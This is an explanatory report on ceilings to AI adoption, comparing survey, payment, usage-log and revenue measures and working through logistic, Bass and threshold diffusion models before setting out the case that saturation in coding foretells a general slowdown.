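# AI adoption ceilings by sector, and what saturation in coding predicts

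## What an adoption ceiling is and how AI adoption is measured

An adoption ceiling is the level at which use of a technology in a given group stops rising, at a given capability and price. Software engineering took up artificial intelligence (AI) tools earlier and faster than any other field, so the question of where the ceilings lie comes up there first. Ramp handles corporate cards and bill payments for American businesses. Its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October 2026 engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending Ramp could sort by department. That spending is now below its summer peak, which raises the question of whether coding is approaching its ceiling and, if so, what that implies for AI use in other fields.

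Adoption ceilings matter for forecasting because many projections of AI's growth, and of the computing power that growth will pay for, extend a trend in revenue or usage. These projections will be too high if the heaviest users have little room to increase their use and no other users make up the difference. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, lists the sustainability of investment in AI infrastructure among the most pressing economic questions about AI. But it also raises the possibility that a few areas, such as software engineering, might use enough tokens (the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, in which AI companies count and price use) to justify the investment.

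Forecasters have three main views of what will follow saturation in coding. Some expect AI adoption as a whole to flatten after coding does, because they think coding had the best tools and the most willing users. Others expect growth in sectors that started later to replace the growth lost in coding. A third group expects only a pause, because they think AI systems that do AI research will produce more capable and cheaper systems, which will raise the ceilings in coding and elsewhere.

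### Saturation, breadth and depth

Saturation is the stage at which growth slows because adoption is close to its ceiling. Growth can also slow for other reasons, and data can show a slowdown that did not happen. For example, monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1% of AI spenders on Ramp appeared to fall 9.7% in August 2026, from $7,976 to $7,205. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian suggested summer holidays and price cuts as possible causes, and warned that the estimate was volatile and might change. Ramp's index later put the August figure at $8,568, above the July figure in the original comparison.

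Breadth of adoption is the share of firms or workers who use AI at all, and depth is how much each adopter uses or spends. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins. If everyone in a 200-person firm asks a chatbot one question each Monday, breadth is 100% and cannot rise, but depth is close to zero. The firm could increase its AI use a hundredfold without adding a user.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*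 estimates that 62% of individuals in the United States used generative AI, at work or at home, in May 2026. Nearly 90% of them use it every week but only about a quarter use it every day, so daily users are roughly 15% of the population. A forecast based on the 62% would therefore leave much less room for growth than one based on the 15%.

An adoption ceiling can be stated in firms, workers, tasks, hours, tokens or dollars, and the choice of unit changes the forecast. Shares of firms, workers or tasks cannot exceed 100%, but token use and spending have no such limit, so their ceilings depend on what people find worth buying at current prices and capabilities.

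These quantities can also flatten at different times. Between the week ending September 25 and the week ending October 23, 2026, the volume of tokens that Ramp tracks for its customers rose 37.1%, while spending on them rose only 8.9%. Kharazian reports that the average price of a token fell 21% over about a month. At that rate, volume has to grow by more than a quarter over the same period to keep spending level, so spending could flatten or fall while use is still rising steeply.

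If people start and supervise each piece of AI work, the length of the working week limits how deep adoption can go. Software agents that ran around the clock would remove that limit, and Sunday would then have about a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14%. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That seems right, but the weekly pattern doesn't show how many tokens each employee's work uses. One engineer can start twenty agents on a Tuesday morning, so the ceiling in tokens may rise a long way even if the ceiling in hours doesn't.

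### Official surveys

The main official source on AI adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. The Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, each round goes to 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million, so any one business answers at most once every twelve weeks.

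The latest national figure is 25.0%, for the period ending November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. Both numbers come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census Bureau results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau reworded the question in October, but the rate hardly changed in the next two rounds. AI use is also slightly higher than businesses had expected. The Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months.

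The survey comes closer than any other regular source to representing all American employers, but its headline question allows only a yes or no answer. A shop whose owner drafted one email with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. One person also has to answer for the whole business, and Allen notes that 10% to 11% of respondents in late 2025 said they did not know. Allen also puts the average number of responses at about 20,000 a round, or one for every ten businesses contacted, so the results could be skewed if the businesses that reply differ from those that don't.

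### Payment records

The Ramp AI Index measures adoption from spending records rather than surveys. It uses card payments, invoices and bank transfers from more than 85,000 American businesses, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it paid for an AI product or service. By this measure, 56.8% of Ramp's customers were adopters in October 2026.

Payment records also show how deeply firms have adopted AI. Kharazian reports that the median firm paying for AI spends $16.32 per employee per month. Among the top 10% the median is $801, and among the top 1% it is about $10,200, roughly 625 times the overall median.

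Ramp's payment data miss free tools and employees' use of personal accounts for work, so Ramp says its results probably understate adoption. The St. Louis Fed, in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), notes that such data also miss AI features built into other software. Payment data can instead overstate adoption when a firm pays for subscriptions that its staff rarely open.

A larger problem is that Ramp's sample leans towards startups and technology firms. In September, 50.0% of the businesses Ramp classes as small paid for AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, the adoption rate for businesses with 250 or more employees averaged 40.7% over the six rounds to early October, by Willison's calculation. Because Ramp's small customers had a higher rate than the country's large employers, size cannot explain the gap between the two sources, and the 56.8% should not be treated as a national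 rate.

Changes in the sample's adoption rate over time are more informative than the rate itself, though even the changes depend on a steady mix of customers. The sample is growing; an earlier Ramp letter, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, put it at more than 70,000 businesses. That letter also described the share of businesses using AI as rapidly approaching 100%, so Ramp turned its attention to depth of use. The index shows a slower rise, of 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026. At that pace, the remaining firms would take about three and a half years to adopt AI, if they all eventually do.

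### Usage logs

AI companies have records of what people ask their systems to do, and some publish summaries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a sample of one million Claude conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026. They came from the Claude.ai chat service and the company's API, which other software uses to access the models. Coding was the most common use, at 35%, according to The Decoder.

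Usage logs are the best evidence of which tasks people use AI for. They cannot provide an adoption rate, because they omit people who do not use the product, and each company's logs cover only its own customers. The company also decides which products to include. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, leaving out the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the report therefore understates use at work.

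A subtler error can arise when users move between products. The Decoder noted that coding on Claude was shifting from the chat service to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a growing share of use. Anyone tracking only the chat service could mistake that shift for a decline in coding. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic began publishing separate figures for the API and for its chat and Cowork products. It also reported the first results from a user survey, because the logs don't record what happens outside a session.

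### Company revenue

An AI company's revenue covers all its paying customers, both households and businesses, in every country where it sells. AI companies often state revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. An unusually good or bad month therefore distorts the annual figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025.

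Recent growth looks much slower, at least among Ramp's customers. Kharazian reports that their spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic between September and October 2026. At those rates, spending would grow about 28% and 6% in a year. But growth over such short periods can mislead. Ramp's weekly data, which cover only customers who use its token-tracking product, imply that spending on Anthropic's tokens grew about 28% in the four weeks to October 23.

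Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it combines breadth, depth and price in one number and comes mostly from a small share of firms. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on the platform, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Total revenue would therefore barely change if thousands of ordinary firms started paying for AI.

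### Why the figures are so far apart

About a quarter of American businesses use AI according to Census data, and more than half do according to data from Ramp. A 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found a share of nearly nine in ten, but its 1,719 respondents work in 97 countries, and 36% of them are at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026), an investor, compares the three sources and argues that they describe different populations, so a gap between them is not evidence that one is wrong.

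Adoption estimates from late 2025 are more comparable because several surveys ran within weeks of each other. Allen compared three of them: the Census Bureau's survey; the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals; and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate from the Census data that weights firms by number of employees.

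| Survey | What the percentage counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, each firm counted once | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using large language models, weighted by employees | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using any AI, weighted by employees | 78% |

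Weighting matters because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workforce. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56.2% weighted by employment. Allen thinks that differences in whom each survey samples and what unit it counts probably explain most of the spread in adoption estimates.

The Census estimates suggest that weighting by employees plays a smaller role than Allen gives it. It lifts the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap to 78%. The rest has to come from causes that Allen treats as secondary. Businesses may still read the Census question as asking about substantial use because an earlier version was worded more narrowly. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributed official rates of 3% to 9% to the narrower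 wording, and the rate did jump once the Bureau broadened the question. Executives may also know more about AI use across the firm than whoever fills in the Bureau's form, or may feel pressure to report it.

The 41% for workers is lower than both of the executives' figures because the 78% counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including people who never use AI. In the same population survey, only 12% of workers had used generative AI daily in the previous week.

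Surveys that measure the same thing can disagree even about whether adoption is rising or falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows three surveys of generative AI use at work. Two, by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming, show adoption still rising towards 50%, while the third, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a decrease. A curve fitted to the third survey would place the peak in the past.

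## How diffusion curves work, from the Bass model to unequal adopters

To estimate an adoption ceiling, forecasters usually fit a diffusion curve, which shows how the share of a group that has adopted a technology rises over time. Most of these curves are S-shaped. Adoption rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling.

Two different processes can produce that shape. People may copy each other, or they may differ in how much they gain from the technology, so that more of them adopt as it gets cheaper. The difference matters to a forecaster because the processes respond differently when the price falls or the technology improves.

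### Where the models come from

Much of the economics of diffusion goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed in American states and crop districts. The curves reduced each area's history to three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it rose and where it stopped. The study attributed much of the difference in speeds and ceilings to how much farmers stood to gain from switching. Griliches (1960) later returned to why the three numbers differed so much from one area to another.

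In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Mansfield (1961) tested a simple model of how a technique spreads from one firm to the next, using data on twelve innovations in four industries.

In 1962 the sociologist Everett Rogers divided adopters, from earliest to latest, into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned a similar idea into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). The equation gave good predictions of the timing and size of peak sales when applied to historical data on eleven consumer durables. Bass also used it for a long-range forecast of color television sales.

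### The logistic curve

Suppose that M firms will eventually adopt a technology and that N of them already have. Each adopter would persuade k other firms a year if none of the firms it met had adopted yet. But a fraction N/M of them already have, so only the remaining 1 − N/M can be persuaded. Adding up over all N adopters gives the number of new adopters per year:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M)

The term kN is how fast adoption would grow without a ceiling. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. It is close to 1 at the start, when adoption grows almost exponentially at the rate k, and it shrinks to zero as N approaches M. Early on, curves with very different ceilings look almost the same.

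Moving the N terms to one side and integrating gives ln[N/(M − N)] = k(t − t₀), which rearranges to

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the inflection point, the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling. The number of new adopters is highest then, at kM/4 a year, and the curve is symmetrical around that date. With k = 1, adoption takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

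Percentage growth, by contrast, equals k(1 − N/M), so it falls from the start. When adoption reaches a quarter of the ceiling, percentage growth is already down to three quarters of its initial rate. A falling growth rate therefore doesn't mean that the inflection point has passed.

The logistic curve cannot start by itself, because with no adopters there is nobody to copy. It also leaves out prices and quality, except through the values a forecaster chooses for k and M. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches described time in the logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the model advances with the calendar.

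### The Bass model

Bass's equation solves the problem of the first adopter. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, derive it from the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. New adopters arrive at the rate dF/dt, and they come from the share 1 − F who are left, so the chance for each remaining person is dF/dt divided by 1 − F. Bass assumed that this chance equals p + qF. Multiplying through by 1 − F gives

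dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p is the rate at which people adopt independently, because of advertising or their own research, regardless of how many others have adopted. The term qF represents adoption by imitation, which grows as adopters become more common. Multiplying the share F by the ceiling, usually written m, gives the number of adopters.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrate from F = 0 at launch. The result is

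(p + qF)/(1 − F) = p·e^((p+q)t)

Solving for F gives the closed form:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

If q is zero, this becomes 1 − e^(−pt), a curve that rises fastest at the start and flattens from then on. If p is zero, the original equation is the logistic equation, with q in place of k.

The peak in new adopters follows from the same equation. Multiplied out, its right-hand side is p + (q − p)F − qF², an upside-down parabola in F, whose highest point is at

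F* = 1/2 − p/(2q)

At that share, (p + qF)/(1 − F) equals q, so e^((p+q)t) = q/p and the peak comes at

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

Sales always peak before half of the eventual adopters have bought, because independent adopters add most to growth at the start. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and decline from then on, as Lilien and colleagues note of blockbuster films.

Textbooks commonly quote average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. These trace back to *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. With these values, new adoptions peak about 6.2 years after launch (ln(0.38/0.03) / (0.03 + 0.38)), when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted.

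| Years after launch | Share of eventual adopters | New independent adopters, points per year | New imitators, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 9% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 23% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 6.2 | 46% | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 81% | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 91% | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Imitation overtakes independent adoption within two years, and only about 21% of all adoptions are independent. New adoptions peak sooner when p is higher. Lilien and colleagues estimate p (independent adoption) at 0.1 and q (imitation) at 0.41 for a room temperature control unit, which implies a peak after 2.8 years, when 38% of eventual buyers have adopted.

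Some of the model's assumptions limit its use for AI. In the basic version, each customer either adopts or doesn't, and nobody buys twice, so a Bass curve can describe how widely AI is adopted but not how heavily each adopter uses it. The basic version also keeps the ceiling fixed. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with changing prices, repeat purchases and successive product generations that take customers from each other.

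Lilien and colleagues warn that borrowed values of p and q come mostly from products that succeeded, so forecasts based on them tend to be too optimistic.

### Unequal adopters and falling costs

An S-curve can also arise when nobody copies anyone. In a threshold model, each firm adopts when its own gain from the technology exceeds the cost. In 1966, the economist Paul David applied this idea to the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more labor on a large one, so it was worth buying only above a certain acreage. As reapers became cheaper relative to farm wages, that acreage fell and smaller farms bought them.

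Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, gives the general formula for the share of firms that have adopted. If G(c) is the share of firms whose gain is below c, and c(t) is the cost at time t, then the share that has adopted is 1 − G(c(t)).

For example, suppose AI tools are worth $100 a month per employee to the average firm. This value varies across firms in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20. The tools cost $150 at first, and the cost falls by $10 a year.

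| Year | Cost | Share of firms that have adopted | New adopters that year, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | 2.3% | 1.7 |
| 2 | $130 | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 3 | $120 | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| 4 | $110 | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 5 | $100 | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| 6 | $90 | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 7 | $80 | 84.1% | 15.0 |
| 8 | $70 | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 9 | $60 | 97.7% | 4.4 |

As the cost falls at a steady pace, adoption becomes worthwhile first for the few firms with exceptional gains, then for the many firms near the average, and finally for the few that gain little. Adoption therefore follows an S-curve even though no firm in the example knows what any other firm is doing.

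A logistic curve with k = 0.85 and its midpoint in year 5 matches all of these figures to within about one percentage point. Someone who fitted that curve would conclude that imitation was strong, even though there was no imitation in this population.

The S-shape depends on how the cost falls as well as on how gains are spread. If the cost dropped from $130 to $70 in a single year, adoption would rise from 7% to 93%. Young notes more generally that little can be said about the curve's shape without knowing both the distribution of gains and the path of the cost.

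The ceiling also depends on the cost. If the cost stopped falling at $80, adoption would stay at 84% until something else changed.

Real markets probably mix both processes. *A Diffusion Model Incorporating Product Benefits, Price, Income and Information* tested a combined model on household durables. Income, price, awareness and uncertainty all affected when people bought. The number of previous buyers mattered only in some product categories, and its effect was usually weak.

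### Telling the explanations apart

A curve can fit adoption data well without showing which process produced the data. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, compared a model of social learning with one in which adopters have different thresholds, and found that the typical adoption curve is consistent with both. The usual pattern of spread across a region also fits both. They conclude that estimating how much each process contributes requires more information about the context.

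Young is somewhat more optimistic. Some features of a curve depend on why people adopt, no matter how much the adopters differ, so the data can at least rule out some explanations. Young starts with a simple case in which people are merely slow to act, then considers three explanations in which adoption depends on what other people do.

If people delay adopting only because they are slow to act, adoption can never speed up. The quickest people adopt first, so those who remain are both fewer and slower. Slowness alone therefore cannot explain adoption that accelerates.

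Under contagion, people adopt after coming into contact with an adopter or hearing about the technology from outside. This is the Bass model with p and q allowed to differ from person to person. Young proves that adoption cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted. He also proves the stricter condition that the rate of new adoption divided by F(1 − F) must fall throughout, whereas in a pure logistic curve that ratio is constant and equal to k. The ratio falls because the people most open to influence adopt early, so those who remain are less responsive.

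Social influence differs from contagion, in which a single contact can be enough, because each person waits until a certain share of the group has adopted. That share varies from person to person. Adoption can then stall far below full use. Suppose that 10% of a group will adopt regardless, another 10% will adopt once a tenth of the group has, and everyone else is waiting for 30%. Adoption stops at 20%. If 10% of the group had been waiting for 20% instead of 30%, everyone would have adopted. A forecaster who saw the curve flatten at 20% could easily mistake the stall for a lack of demand.

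Under social learning, people wait for evidence that the technology has benefited others. This evidence builds up, so the whole history of adoption matters as well as its current level. Young finds that adoption must slow at the start, because the initial optimists run out while there are still few results to learn from. It may then accelerate, even past the halfway point and sometimes faster than exponentially. The last to adopt tend to be those who were pessimistic to begin with, slow to change their minds, poorly informed or likely to gain only a little.

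Griliches's corn data seem to contradict this explanation, because adoption accelerated strongly in the early years. Young answers that farmers saw results only once per growing season, so the evidence arrived in batches. The published version of Young's article illustrates the method with another classic study of hybrid corn, by the sociologists Ryan and Gross.

Young's stricter condition correctly rules out contagion for the curve in the table of falling costs. The ratio falls from 0.91 in year 3 to 0.80 in year 5, then rises back to 0.91 in year 7. No contagion process can produce that rise, however varied the population.

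However, the evidence for the rise is slight. In year 7 the rise amounts to about 1.4 percentage points of extra adoption a year, and surveys of AI use disagree by far more than that. The calculation also relies on knowing the ceiling, because a wrong one changes every value of F. Young doesn't claim the method can identify the cause of a curve, and says it is no substitute for good data on individual adopters. The proofs assume a large population whose members meet at random, but real firms deal mostly with their own suppliers, customers and competitors.

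### How mixed populations affect p and q

If unequal adopters can produce an S-curve without imitation, a large estimate of q may reflect differences between people. *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods* (Bemmaor, 1994) showed that both the Bass model and Mansfield's model can be derived from a mix of consumers who differ in how likely they are to buy.

The technical appendix to Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, gives the formulas. The chance that a given person has bought by time t is

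(1 − e^(−bt))·exp(−η·e^(−bt))

The number b sets the pace for everyone, while η differs between people, and a higher η means a later purchase. Nothing in the formula refers to other buyers. If η follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers, with shape α and scale β, then averaging over the population gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + β·e^(−bt))^α

When α = 1, this is exactly the Bass curve, with b in place of p + q and β in place of q/p. The textbook averages therefore describe a population where people copy each other and q is 0.38 just as well as one where nobody copies anyone, b is 0.41 and η averages about 12.7. The ratio q/p measures the strength of imitation relative to independent adoption in the first population, and how much people differ in the second.

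The marketing scholars Christophe Van den Bulte and Stefan Stremersch compared published estimates from many countries and found support for the second reading. The ratio q/p tended to be higher where incomes were more unequal, as it would be if richer households simply bought first.

Mixing also makes estimates of q change as more data come in. Bemmaor and Lee assumed the mixed formula was correct and fitted the ordinary Bass model to it. In populations more varied than the Bass model implies, the estimate of q rose with each added period, while the estimates of p and the ceiling fell. In less varied populations, the opposite happened.

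The same drift appears in real data. In Bemmaor and Lee's estimates for one hybrid corn data set, q rose from 0.747 with 11 years of data to 0.804 with 14. For CT scanners, q fell from 0.622 with 11 half-years of data to 0.367 with 18, and p more than tripled. A forecaster who read q as the strength of word of mouth among hospitals would have concluded that it had fallen by about 40% in three and a half years.

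A more flexible model that allows for differences among adopters doesn't reliably forecast better. Bemmaor and Lee's version fitted past data better than the Bass model, with an average error of 2.27 against 3.09 across twelve data sets. But its average error in forecasting three periods ahead was larger, at 7.51 against 6.43. Its three-period errors were less than half the Bass model's on the 1948 corn data but almost five times as large on the 1943 corn data.

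Although mixing inflates estimates of q, when people really do imitate each other, differences between them can slow adoption. *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers* (2021) compares uniform Bass populations with ones whose members differ. Differences in p alone or in q alone always slow diffusion. When both vary, diffusion can be faster or slower, but it is slower if the people most likely to adopt independently are also the most open to influence. A forecaster therefore cannot correct an estimate of q by simply reducing it, because the right correction depends on how much imitation there is, which is what q is meant to measure.

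### Cheaper and better AI models

For AI, the most useful difference between the imitation and threshold models is how they respond to a change in price. In the earlier example, the threshold model and the logistic curve with k = 0.85 follow almost the same path up to the point where half of firms have adopted and the tools cost $100. They separate as soon as the cost stops falling by $10 a year.

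| Cost over the next year | Adoption if firms respond only to cost | Adoption if firms only copy each other |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to $90, as before | 69% | 70% |
| Stays at $100 | 50% | 70% |
| Falls to $80 | 84% | 70% |

If the cost stays at $100 for five years, adoption remains at 50% among firms that respond only to cost but reaches 99% among firms that copy each other.

The generalized Bass model that Lilien and colleagues describe accounts for prices by multiplying the speed of adoption by a factor that rises when prices are cut. If a 1% cut raised the speed by 1.5%, a cut from $100 to $80 would speed up adoption by 30% that year and bring the imitators to 75% instead of 70%. But the ceiling would stay the same, so the cut would only bring forward purchases that would have happened anyway. In a threshold model, the same cut brings in firms that would otherwise never have adopted.

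In the threshold model, an AI upgrade that raised every firm's gain by $20 would have the same effect on adoption as a $20 price cut. An upgrade that helped only software companies would increase adoption only among them. In the imitation model, a better product does not change the forecast unless the forecaster changes p, q or the ceiling.

The threshold model can also describe depth, which the basic Bass model leaves out. A firm can hand each of its tasks to AI once the gain exceeds the cost of having AI do it and checking the result. Suppose the example's figures describe 100 tasks instead of a population of firms. At a cost of $100 per task, the firm uses AI for 50 tasks and spends $5,000. At $80 it uses AI for 84 tasks and spends about $6,700. At $60 it uses AI for 98 tasks but spends only about $5,900, so spending peaks while use is still rising.

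The cost in these examples has to include everything a firm gives up to use AI, such as staff time, software changes and the risk of errors. The median paying firm on Ramp spends so little on AI that cheaper tokens would barely change its total cost, but a model that made fewer mistakes might lower it a lot. The heaviest spenders have much more reason to respond to token prices.

There are still few formal models of AI diffusion. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) lists only a handful, including a Bass model of AI patents and an epidemic-style model of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Both assume some form of contagion, so a good fit would not show that firms copy each other. The paper's own model is logistic, with a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop.

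Price cuts and model releases can provide better evidence, because a forecaster can compare adoption just before and just after them. Token volume on Ramp jumped as prices fell in the autumn of 2026, as one would expect if customers respond to cost, but the figures don't show how much volume would have grown at the old price.

Contagion would be easier to rule out for breadth. More than half of Ramp's customers already pay for AI, so Young's result implies that contagion could not make that share accelerate again. If the share did accelerate after a price cut or a major release, falling costs or rising gains would be a more likely cause.

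## The case that saturation in coding foretells a general slowdown

The argument for a general slowdown, in which AI adoption as a whole flattens after coding does, is that coding gave AI better conditions than any other kind of office work. If use stops rising there, it should stop rising elsewhere too, and at a lower level. In the threshold model, programming tasks were those whose gains most clearly exceeded the cost. Once the next programming task is no longer worth handing to AI, tasks with smaller gains are unlikely to be worth it either.

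The argument combines points from The Economist, a trading firm, Ramp's lead economist and two computer scientists. None of them makes the whole argument, and some would reject its conclusion.

### Why coding was the best case

In August 2026, The Economist's *Whether office workers will actually use artificial intelligence is the next challenge* listed four ways coding differs from fields such as law, finance and customer service.

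One advantage AI has in coding is abundant training data. Programmers publish huge amounts of open-source code, which makes up almost a fifth of the training data for some models. Nobody publishes customer complaints or contract negotiations on that scale.

Code is also easy to test. Engineers routinely write code to check other code, which catches many of a model's errors before they do damage, and the test results help improve the models. It is much harder to check whether a call calmed an angry customer.

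Coding also involves little human interaction. Most of what a programmer needs to know is in the code base or in software connected to it, whereas much of what a negotiator needs to know is in people's heads or on their faces.

Finally, engineers are used to learning new tools because programming languages change every few years, and many took up AI without waiting for their employers. Call-center agents usually have neither the freedom nor a reason to experiment, and regulation makes lawyers and bankers cautious.

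AI companies are trying to recreate these conditions in other fields. The legal AI company Harvey trains its tools partly on AI-generated data. Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, analyzes thousands of call transcripts to work out unwritten rules, such as how staff handle refunds. According to The Economist, the engineers' enthusiasm may be the hardest condition to copy.

But enthusiasm is also the weakest reason to expect a low ceiling in other sectors. It mainly affects how soon adoption reaches the ceiling, while training data, testing and human interaction affect how many tasks AI can do well, and so how high the ceiling is. A call center where managers decide whether to use AI may start years late and then have every employee using it within a month.

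### The revenue that data centers need

The Economist estimates that annual AI revenue must grow from about $150 billion now to about $2.5 trillion by the end of the decade to cover the cost of the data centers being built. That is almost a seventeenfold increase, so revenue would have to nearly double every year until the end of 2030.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Economist, estimates that coding brought in more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined recurring revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If coding supplied half of the $150 billion and then stopped growing, revenue from everything else would have to grow about 32-fold.

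Other fields are growing quickly, but from a low base. Three sellers of legal AI tools, Harvey, Clio and Legora, roughly doubled their combined recurring revenue in a year, to $1 billion. If they kept doubling until the end of 2030, they would reach about $20 billion, less than 1% of the requirement. These figures understate what lawyers spend on AI, since many also use general-purpose chatbots. Even so, four coding start-ups grew much faster, from about $800 million to $6 billion in little more than a year.

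*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026), a much blunter attack on the industry, puts the requirement at $3 trillion or more by the end of 2030. Zitron starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centers at $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt and gives a total cost of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but those inputs multiply out to between $15 trillion and $19 trillion. Developers also rarely build everything they plan, so The Economist's figure is safer.

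Both figures describe what investors need to earn, not what customers will pay. If revenue fell short, lenders could lose a great deal of money even as AI use kept rising. Companies could also cancel data centers, which would reduce the revenue investors need.

### When computing costs more than labor

The trading firm Citadel Securities gave a more general reason to expect a ceiling. In February 2026, Frank Flight of the firm replied to a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which self-improving AI spreads through the economy almost without limit (Fortune, 2026). Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) argues that technologies have historically spread along an S-curve, which flattens because later adopters gain less, integration is expensive and regulation arrives.

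The note adds that the cost of computing would also limit adoption, and Flight writes that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Automating white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than businesses use today, so rapid automation would push up the price of computing. Firms would keep a human worker on any task where the computing cost more than the worker. For example, a firm that pays $40 in wages to process an insurance claim would switch if AI did it for $25, but not if competition for chips pushed the AI's cost up to $45.

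So far, token prices have fallen instead. The average price that businesses on Ramp pay per million tokens dropped 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September.

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper tasks, though. Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, argues that the computing an AI agent needs grows with the square of a task's complexity, because the model reprocesses everything it has done so far at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens over a ten-step task and about 5 million over a hundred-step task, or about 92 times as many. AI companies discount text that a model has just processed, which reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it.

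Flight's example is Uber, whose chief technology officer said in mid-April that the company had already used up its AI budget. If the budget was for the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned.

The limit on spending is real, but it applies to each task separately, and there is no natural reason for it to fall at an engineer's salary. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding costs will pass developers' salaries by 2028. A firm could sensibly pay that much if AI at least doubled what each developer delivered. The top 1% of spenders on Ramp already pay a median of about $122,000 a year per employee for AI. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested about twice that, $250,000 a year in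 tokens, for an engineer earning $500,000.

A second kind of limit seemed to appear in the summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) examined the first month of Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Kharazian concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for performance.

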